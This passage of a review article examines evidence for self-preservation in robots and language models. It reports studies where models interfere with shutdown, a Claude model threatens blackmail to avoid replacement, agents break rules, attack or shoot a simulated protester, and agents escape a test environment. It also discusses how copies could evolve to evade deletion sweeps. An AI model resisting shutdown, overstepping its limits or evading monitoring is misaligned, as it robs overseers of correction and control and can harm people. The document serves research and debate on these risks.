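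The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If she pressed the switch half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to bypass her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. A robot that keeps learning what people value becomes more certain, so its incentive to defer shrinks.

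*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the original game's assumption that the person is fully informed. When she and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have an incentive to disable the switch even if she is perfectly rational.

### Which robots meet the premises

None of the robots described so far meets all five premises in a situation where a person controls the switch. The evolved robots mostly don't meet the first premise, because they had no score or couldn't access it. Steels's and Walter's machines were designed to protect themselves.

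The walking robots of Kumar and colleagues come closer to self-preservation that follows from another goal, because staying upright gave them more time to earn reward. But their training didn't connect reward with an off switch or with the person holding it.

The ForageWorld agents had more to lose and more ways to protect themselves, but they were rewarded directly for their health, so most of their self-protection was not a means to another goal. The second premise does not hold for Yoshida and Man's uncoupled Possessor, because once it was well fed, it lost no reward when the run ended.

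An experiment could test the argument more directly by adding a switch to the storeroom. The robot would earn points only for boxes, and a person would sometimes come to switch it off, but the robot could block her way. If the argument is right, a robot that earns a point per step should learn to block her. It should stop blocking her once further training takes away a point for each step, gives it as many points as it loses by being switched off, or counts a second robot's boxes towards its score.

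That still wouldn't show whether the robot had foreseen the effect of the switch or had only learned what used to work. To find out, the experimenter would have to add the switch after training and tell the robot what the switch does. The small networks in these experiments can't process such an explanation, but a language model can.

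## Language models in control of robots and simulated foragers

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. It can control a robot it has never practised with if software sends it the sensor readings and carries out the commands it writes. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes tests from September 2026 of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the most capable models at the time. The models received camera images and replied with positions for a pair of robot arms.

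Unlike the controllers of the earlier robots, a language model neither evolved nor learned in the body it controls. Floreano and Mondada's controllers spread because they kept a simulated battery charged, and Kumar's network learned to walk over the course of many simulated falls. In the robot-arm tests, which also included a model built for robots, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Qian and colleagues had rewarded their walking robot for avoiding overheating.

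The model also usually runs on a remote computer, so switching off the robot leaves the model intact. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter Marshall compares a model that interferes with a shutdown to a rabbit fleeing a fox. A rabbit rebuilds its gut lining every few days from the food the lining absorbs, and it stays alive only while such work continues. The model does nothing comparable to keep itself going.

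This makes selection and bodily rewards unlikely sources of any self-preservation in these systems. Two of the five routes remain plausible, instrumental self-preservation and the imitated kind, in which a model copies the people and machines in its training text. A model may also have misread its instructions to mean that it should keep going.

### A robot dog and a red button

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. A big red button in the room was labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the dog down at its next action. In some trials, after the camera had shown a person pressing the button, the model interfered with the shutdown.

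The model interfered with shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the physical robot is about 11 to 60 per cent, compared with 42 to 62 per cent in simulation. The two results are therefore compatible, and the physical trials mainly show that the behaviour can occur on real hardware. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

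Palisade's summary of the trials does not name the model, which makes the figures hard to generalize, because models differ enormously in this respect.

The set-up is close to the storeroom experiment proposed earlier, since a language model can work out from a label that the button would end the patrol. But the patrol was always unfinished when someone pressed the button. A trial in which a second robot dog took over, or the patrol had already ended, would show whether the model interfered to get the patrol finished.

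### Thirteen models and some unfinished maths

Palisade's researchers had already studied the same behaviour without a robot. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could request the problem anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

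The results varied widely with the model and the wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Adding that it should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent, but telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

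Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Developers usually put standing rules like this in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was there. If a strong, fixed drive to stay on caused the interference, moving the instruction should make little difference.

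### When the prompt puts shutdown first

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply unsure which of two instructions to follow. In July 2025, the team responded to Palisade's early results with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, for which it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar set of maths problems. The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, a stricter measure than Palisade's.

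Without warning, Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. Many of its other responses were fairly innocent, such as trying to hand in its answers early. When the user's message included a warning that a shutdown might come and an instruction to allow it, Gemini complied in 84 per cent of trials. In the remaining trials, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least save its work. In 89 per cent of those, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

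The team then rewrote the message to say that allowing shutdown came before everything else. They also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 trials, and in another 1,000 when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 trials each. When the team went back to the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had handed in its answers, all three models complied every time.

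The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. They saw a risk of accidents, because a user cannot foresee every situation in which two instructions might conflict. They did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but this test cannot measure one because its results depend too much on wording.

Palisade was testing clearer instructions at the same time, and published its results while the DeepMind team was still preparing its post. Unlike DeepMind, Palisade found that clearer instructions did not end resistance completely. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they also worked less well than DeepMind's. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* describes a later Palisade study that included GPT-5. One prompt told models in capital letters that they must allow shutdown, and that this outranked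 any other instruction. Removing the ambiguity again reduced resistance but often did not end it. The two groups' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Much of the difference comes from the prompts' exact wording, including whether they tell the model what it has to do to comply.

A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, checked this with Palisade's code and scoring. The model o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's prompt, somewhat below the 23.4 per cent Palisade found. It resisted in none of 100 trials with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. The stricter scoring therefore does not explain DeepMind's result. But neither DeepMind nor the participant tested Grok 4, the model that clear instructions had affected least.

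Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks people should not infer too much from Palisade's study. It used a single task in which resisting did no serious harm, and when the models were instructed to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve may be evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for trials with the instruction, but users won't always include it, and without it three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

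### Whether obedience settles the matter

In the discussion below DeepMind's post, a critic objected that a model can infer that staying on would help it finish a task, yet still obey an explicit order because it gives the order more weight. On this view, better prompts hide this instrumental reasoning without removing it, and no prompt can forbid every harmful act that might help with a task.

In reply, one of the researchers distinguished two versions of the argument. In the narrow version, a model resists being switched off because that would stop its current task. In the general version, training has left it with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that instruction-following and the narrow version together explained all the results. The critic answered that people had always been worried about the narrow kind of reasoning, repeated over many tasks.

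This narrows the disagreement a lot. Both sides accept that a model may interfere with a shutdown to finish a task. A misread instruction can be the first step, since a model that wrongly puts the maths ahead of the shutdown then has a reason to stay on. They still disagree about whether such reasoning will grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and whether instructions will keep outweighing it. Trials that last a few minutes can't answer either question.

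### Telling the explanations apart

Three changes to a shutdown trial would help to distinguish the explanations:

| Change | If instrumental | If imitated | If the model misread its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on no longer helps the task | Resistance stops | May continue | Stops |
| The prompt clearly puts shutdown first | May continue | May continue | Stops |
| More dramatic wording, same consequences | Little change | Increases | Little change |

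DeepMind made the first two changes, and resistance stopped after each one. This counts against imitation as the main cause in the maths trials. The result best fits a model that had misread its instructions, although a model with a weak instrumental reason to stay on would also behave this way.

Evidence on the third change is mixed. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more often when a message said that they would never run again. They may have been imitating fiction, since the line could come from a film, or they may have resisted because a permanent shutdown would leave them no chance to finish their maths later. DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect, but the team added it only to prompts that had already reduced resistance to zero. A cleaner test would compare flat and dramatic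 announcements of the same permanent shutdown, using an instruction vague enough that models sometimes resist.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied usefulness and drama separately, using ten newer models. They gave each model seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In some tasks, the shortcut kept a computer or a training run going past its planned end. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

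Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 trials to 37 in 210. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference, and adding existential language changed the rate by only half a percentage point. The models responded far more to what the shortcut would achieve than to how the prompt described the situation, as the instrumental explanation predicts. However, many of the shortcuts had nothing to do with keeping the model running, including one of those taken most often, which moved budget credits from another team. The study is therefore better evidence that models break rules to finish tasks than that they protect themselves.

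Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that models resist shutdown because they pursue goals, have access to tools and are aware of their situation, and that a survival instinct plays no part. This is plausible for the maths trials but harder to accept as a general account, because some tests use scenarios that strongly suggest what the model should do next. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. A model might do this to keep itself running, or because it is completing a familiar kind of story.

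The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers the model two choices and asks for both the superficial thoughts it would show users and its "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A judge then looks for self-preservation in the decisions that follow from each set of thoughts. The model may invent a secret motive because the prompt asks for one.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a comparison that does not depend on what a model says about its motives. The model decides the same case twice, once as the system in use, which faces replacement, and once as the proposed replacement. Suppose the new system would make 5 per cent fewer errors. If the model recommends keeping the old system when assigned the old system's role, but replacing it when assigned the new one's, its role has changed its judgement. But people in those two positions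 often argue this way, so the model could be imitating them.

### Putting self-preservation in through text

The most direct test of imitation is to change the training text and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small set of examples. In one example, someone asks whether the model is alive, and the answer says that it is not biologically alive, then explains why its continued operation matters.

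The researchers tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios. In one, the model was a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to another system. It argued clearly that it should continue, but neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone, and a judge gave it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. First-person answers like the one about being alive had the strongest effect. Versions that listed the practical drawbacks of replacement, without giving the model a stake of its own, had less effect.

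So training on text alone can lead a model to argue for its own continuation, even in new situations. This does not show that the much larger text collections used to train ordinary models had the same effect. Arguing for continuation is also milder than interfering with a shutdown.

The training text that makes a model resist shutdown may also be hard to find. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find small sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They collected 6,575 sets covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of the sets predicted the side effect correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An engineer who removed every story about a computer refusing to be switched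 off could therefore still leave in text that makes a model resist. Calling this imitation would be imprecise, because the model would not be copying anything the text depicts.

### Agents that forage, share and attack

The robots in earlier sections foraged because evolution or reward had shaped them to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a similar world without training them for it or giving them a goal in the prompt. The world was a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from each energy source. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

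The agents found food efficiently. Those controlled by GPT-4o mini, the only model tested in the first reproduction experiment, reproduced without being told to. Masumori and Ikegami then set up two harder tests. In the first, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food anywhere. In the second, an agent was told to fetch treasure within 20 steps, but the route crossed poison that would kill it.

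| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed orders to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

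When the route was safe, every model obeyed in all trials except GPT-4o mini, which did so in half.

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials, too few for a precise estimate. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told that it was a player in a simulation game. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

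Masumori and Ikegami call their results evidence of genuine survival instincts, but such an instinct should show up in both tests, and it mostly didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1 mini never attacked but usually refused to cross. Only GPT-4o both attacked often and avoided the poison. Refusing to cross is also weak evidence of self-preservation, because an agent might refuse only because dying on the way would stop it from bringing back the treasure. The prompt said that the agent would die "soon" after stepping on the poison, so it was unclear whether it could reach the treasure first.

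The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this behavior. In it, the two researchers told each agent that it would die if its energy fell below zero and that it could "attack and kill" others for theirs. They also gave the agent's age as the number of steps it had survived, and asked for its thoughts and feelings. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will recognize a survival story, and with no other goal on offer, staying alive is the obvious aim. The researchers tried milder phrases for attacking and got similar results. A better check would also replace death with something neutral, for example by calling energy a score and saying that an agent whose score runs out leaves the grid. The models ran on their developers' servers, so when an agent died, the simulation only stopped sending requests on its behalf.

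Masumori and Ikegami explain the behavior as imitation. They suggest that human writing about decisions and resources is full of survival reasoning, which models absorb as they learn to predict text. Their data fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a survival instinct.

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave agents, one of them running on GPT-4o, the explicit goal of staying alive in a text adventure. The agents' choices became less ethical as the danger increased. This shows what a model may sacrifice for a goal that people give it, but not whether it would adopt that goal unprompted.

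### Newer models

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The evidence came from few studies or narrow settings, and none of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting self-preservation in ordinary use.

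IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later and much longer game, in which the testing company Vals AI had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. An exploding monster destroyed the chest holding the rare items the model had collected. For hours afterwards, the model did little except grow potatoes, and it repeatedly noted that it should carry important things with it. It also mistook sugar cane for the monster. Carrying valuables is a sensible way to protect progress in the game, but growing potatoes instead of continuing the quest is not. A single run cannot show why the model behaved this way, although viewers could easily interpret the behavior as fear.

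*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested five newer models on a simulated delivery robot in November 2026. The test shows what a model may do when a person blocks its task, but it was not a test of self-preservation, because nobody tried to switch the robot off. In 21 of 30 trials, GPT-5.6 shot a protester blocking the warehouse door, then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 did not shoot anyone in any scenario.

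Telling GPT-5.6 that it was in a simulation made it more restrained. In a scene where a man was beating a warehouse worker, it shot the attacker in 7 of 10 trials when it wasn't told this and 1 of 10 when it was, according to the Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026). GPT-4o had also attacked less often when Masumori and Ikegami mentioned a game. Tests that models recognize as artificial may therefore make them look safer than they are. Such tests can also make models look less safe than they are, as may have happened with Gemini, which often treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

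## Whether evolution would make machines preserve themselves

In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. They wrote that intelligence in AI is separate from survival and can serve whatever goals people set.

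This argument covers only self-preservation that arises through selection. A language model that keeps a computer running to finish some maths problems doesn't need to have evolved. A machine that evolves also won't necessarily acquire a survival instinct, because selection spreads whatever gets genomes copied. That led Floreano and Mondada's robots to recharge, but it led Montanier and Bredeche's to leave food they could have used.

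### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks that natural selection already applies to AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, selection requires only a population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies as a result. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces creates these conditions. He expected selection to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

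One company might sell software for storeroom robots that asks a supervisor before every unusual move, while a competitor's software carries on without asking and delivers more boxes. If customers buy the second product and the first company copies its design, after a few rounds no robot on the market will ask a supervisor, even though no customer wanted a robot that was harder to supervise. But weaker supervision is not the same as self-preservation. A robot that resisted its owners would spread this way only if customers liked that resistance, or overlooked it because it came with something else they wanted.

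The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they hold that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. They compare AI to domesticated animals. An essay from Human Progress defines domestication by human control over reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and a dog that attacks people rarely gets the chance. House cats, most of which roam freely, are only partly domesticated. Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, according to their abstract, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints.

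Estep sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument too, but finds that current AI has little of what natural selection usually works with, such as large populations of variants, a regular source of new variation, and generations that reproduce and die.

A commercial model also gains less from staying on than an evolved robot does. In mEDEA, staying charged gave a robot's genome more chances to spread. A developer can switch a language model off for good and still use its training data, code and methods in the next one, so running longer does not by itself give a model more successors. A model that resisted retirement might have fewer, because its developer would have a reason to train the next one differently.

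### Robots that need a factory

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considered machines whose bodies evolve as well. For such robots to reproduce, a computer first makes a new genome by mutating one parent's genome or mixing two, and then something has to build the robot that the genome describes. No 3D printer at the time could make a working robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors. The practical alternative was to print some body parts and have industrial robot arms join them to ready-made components.

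In 2005, robots made of modules called Molecubes built replicas of themselves, but the replicas were identical, so there were no differences for selection to act on. Two later projects built successive generations of varied robots, with only one physical robot existing at a time. Physical robots can therefore have inheritance and variation, but people still control the copying because they provide the parts and the assembly line. The swarms that evolved without a score passed genomes between a fixed number of robots, so a genome could spread to every robot in the arena but could not increase their number.

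Eiben and colleagues nevertheless wanted safeguards in place before the technology matured. Robots that multiplied quickly could use up space, energy or materials. Robots that evolved to do a task well could harm people in the process, for example by cutting up car tyres for rubber. They could also become so much better than people at making decisions that people lost some of their autonomy. Robots with only the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, and none of these dangers requires a robot to resist being switched off.

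Their main proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility, which could count the robots, limit how many it built per day, test each new one and stop production. They warn that evolving robots might find ways around these controls. They think robots are very unlikely to find another way to reproduce, and more likely to stop sharing the data people use to monitor them.

Selection works against avoiding the facility while it is the only place that makes robots, because a genome that leads its robot to stay away leaves no copies. But if the facility turns away robots whose records show harmful behaviour, selection favours faulty recorders in harmful robots, because those robots get through and their genomes spread. Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also warn against relying on values that engineers build into the first robots,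 because later generations may lose those values. Someone would therefore have to check each new robot.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Luc Steels, whose own robots had competed with lamps for power, published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* with the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry. *Evolvable AI* warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control weakens. Steels and his colleagues expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation even among very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

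Such systems would not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. It adds that people and AI systems use the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take some that people need to survive.

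Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. The programs can also get better at changing themselves. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which are bug fixes and coding problems, and that success on them largely determines which programs are used to produce new ones. By the article's own definition, this makes it a breeder scenario, because people still control which variants the system keeps, even though self-modification produces them faster.

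### Breeding for ability

Boudry replied in a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses a longer essay. He mainly argues that companies, regulators and customers all push AI towards obedience and helpfulness, much as breeders made dogs docile. Müller and colleagues had already addressed this comparison. They argued that animal breeders selected traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. AI developers, they said, select for cognitive ability, which may close the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in charge.

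Whether evolution would make machines preserve themselves depends on how ability and obedience are related among the systems a developer chooses from. Suppose she has four AI agents that score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on a test of ability, and that obey an order to stop 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the time. If she copies the two best scorers, the average score rises from 75 to 85 and average obedience falls from 91 to 85 per cent. If she first rejects any agent that obeys less than 90 per cent of the time, the best two left are those that scored 80 and 70. Copying them raises average obedience to 92.5 per cent, but the whole gain in ability is lost and the average score stays at 75.

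These figures depend on the assumption that more capable agents are less obedient, and the evidence on this is mixed. Boudry's chess programs are evidence against it. The most capable language models in Palisade's maths trials usually resisted shutdown when nobody had told them to allow it, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in later tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that even careful breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Such testing easily misses rare failures. An agent that ignores one in 10,000 orders to stop has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 tests. If it were given a million such orders in use, it would ignore about 100.

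Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts that this is probably true and not without risk, but points out that breeders also judged dogs by outward behaviour for millennia, knowing nothing of genetics. This shows that breeding can work without an understanding of the mechanism. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because one dog that bites harms a few people at most, whereas millions of copies of a model can share the same fault. A system can also behave differently when it is being tested, as Ofria's programs did in Avida.

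### When many people do the selecting

A single breeder can put safety first, but AI has many breeders. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and change them. Müller and colleagues argue that this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. Even if the original company selects for docility, an online platform may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at breaking into computers.

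Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds this way. Having many selectors with different aims may also make AI systems less likely to all become selfish in the same way. If a hacker breeds a harmful program, Boudry thinks the harm comes from the hacker's intentions, not from blind evolution.

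He is right that selection by many people is not the same as no human selection. But by the test of domestication, a program stays domesticated only while people control its reproduction. A hacker who releases a self-copying program loses that control, whatever traits the hacker selected for. So as more people breed programs, more people could start an ecosystem scenario, by accident or on purpose.

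The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether evolved or learned in training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help a system gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that real deception must serve the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. He counts a moth's misleading wing patterns because they helped its ancestors leave offspring, but he doesn't count deceptive behaviour by a language model in use, because the model isn't copied more often when it fools someone. He adds that companies respond to such behaviour by training against it.

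His point holds better for a model in use than for one under test. If a model passes a safety test by giving a misleading answer, the developer may release it and base later models on it, so the deception helps it leave successors. This feedback is weaker than in nature because developers can change the test or inspect the model in other ways.

### Controls that select for evasion

Müller and colleagues' most distinctly evolutionary argument is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program are spreading on the internet, and ten of them carry a change that helps them hide. A security sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders. The hiders' share then changes according to

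hiders per ordinary copy after the sweep = hiders per ordinary copy before × (0.50 / 0.01)

Hiders make up 0.1 per cent of the population before the first sweep and nearly 5 per cent after it. If the survivors copy themselves back up to 10,000 before each new sweep, the hiders' share reaches 71 per cent after the second and 99 per cent after the third. A sweep that deleted only half of the ordinary copies would not have favoured these hiders.

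The argument holds only if the copies vary and can recover between sweeps. If they are all identical, each sweep deletes 99 per cent of them and nothing adapts. A hider with a 50 per cent chance of deletion must copy itself at least once before the next sweep, or the hiders die out. The institute warns in its announcement that control selects for escape unless it is perfect. This is a little too strong, because imperfect control can still wipe out a population if it removes every variant faster than that variant can replace itself. People eradicated smallpox without preventing every infection, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated.

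A program that evades deletion is resisting shutdown, but selection would not necessarily make every copy protect itself. In another invented case, one program spends all day copying itself, makes four copies and is then deleted. A second spends half the day hiding, makes two copies and survives, so three remain. If every copy does the same, after five days there are 1,024 programs of the first kind and 243 of the second. This follows the logic of Hamilton's rule, because exact copies are as closely related as possible. An evolved program might not resist having its computer switched off if it had already spread to other computers.

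### How many generations it would take

Boudry wrote in his first essay that blind selection would take thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation, and in the later one that it would take millions of rounds. Narrower protective behaviour can evolve much faster, since Floreano and Mondada's robots evolved homing in at most 240 generations. But Boudry is writing about a general drive that persists across situations, and no robot has evolved one.

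The time a given number of generations takes also depends on how long each one lasts. A thousand generations would take 500 years if companies replaced their models every six months, but about six weeks for a program that copied itself once an hour.

AI could also need fewer generations than animals do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit what earlier ones learned. It also describes a third kind, in which the agent decides how much effort to put into searching for improvements. Unlike Floreano and Urzelai's robots, an AI agent can save what it has acquired, such as notes and code, for its successors. It can also change its design on purpose instead of relying on random mutation. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". Rapid change would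 still favour self-preservation only if systems that preserved themselves left more copies, or if agents chose it as a means to another goal.

### Copying without permission

*Reply to Boudry* cites two studies to show that the threat is close. In one, current AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. In the other, they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they copied themselves to. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think they open the way to an ecosystem scenario. How far each kind of machine has come depends on several conditions at once:

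| System | What makes the copies | What the copies inherit | What introduces changes | What decides which copies spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots with evolving bodies | A facility that people supply | A genome for body and controller | Mutation and mixing | The people who run the facility |
| Commercial language models | The developer | Everything in an exact copy; data and methods in a new model | Engineers and training | The developer, under pressure from customers and regulators |
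| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable computers | The published model and any saved changes | Further training and merging | Many separate users |
| A program that copies itself without permission | The program | Its code, and any memory it saves | Copying errors or deliberate edits | Access to computers and escape from deletion |

Only the last row describes an ecosystem. A single unauthorized copy meets the first condition, but evolution also requires that the copies differ, pass on their differences and keep copying themselves for many generations.

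A reader of Boudry's second essay thought the boundary had already collapsed when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader described the agents' use of many short-lived computing environments as functional self-preservation and replication. But METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. That fits the argument from goals better than the argument from selection, since starting many agents for one job does not create a line of descendants.

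*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. If a company runs 100 robots of different designs and never replaces those that burn out, the remaining robots will on average be better at staying cool. Such sorting can make protective behaviour more common, but it leaves fewer robots each time and produces no better designs unless the survivors themselves change. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* sets much stricter conditions for computers to take over from humans. The computers would have to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

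Escaped software would still fall short of that, because it would run on computers and electricity that people provide. Boudry compares such software to computer viruses, which have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and to parasites, which rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison would weaken if robots could build and repair data centres and power stations without people, because the software would no longer need its hosts. Boudry also notes that humans, who did not depend on any one prey, wiped out several species of large animals.

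AI bred for obedience might also keep some of that obedience after escaping, as feral dogs keep many traits of domestic ones. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, confirms that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, and that it is not always a one-way process. But if obedience slowed a program's spread, selection would favour copies that had lost it.

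### Proposals to control replication

Müller and colleagues propose restricting which AI systems can replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. They want humans to keep central control over reproduction, and the institute's announcement says this control must be "absolute and complete". Such control is easier to maintain over robots that need a factory than over a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

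Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but say that regulators cannot use it without a way to tell when a system has become too capable of evolving. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
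- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting itself or through further training
- whether rewards, market success, survival or evasion select among the variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar means of acting

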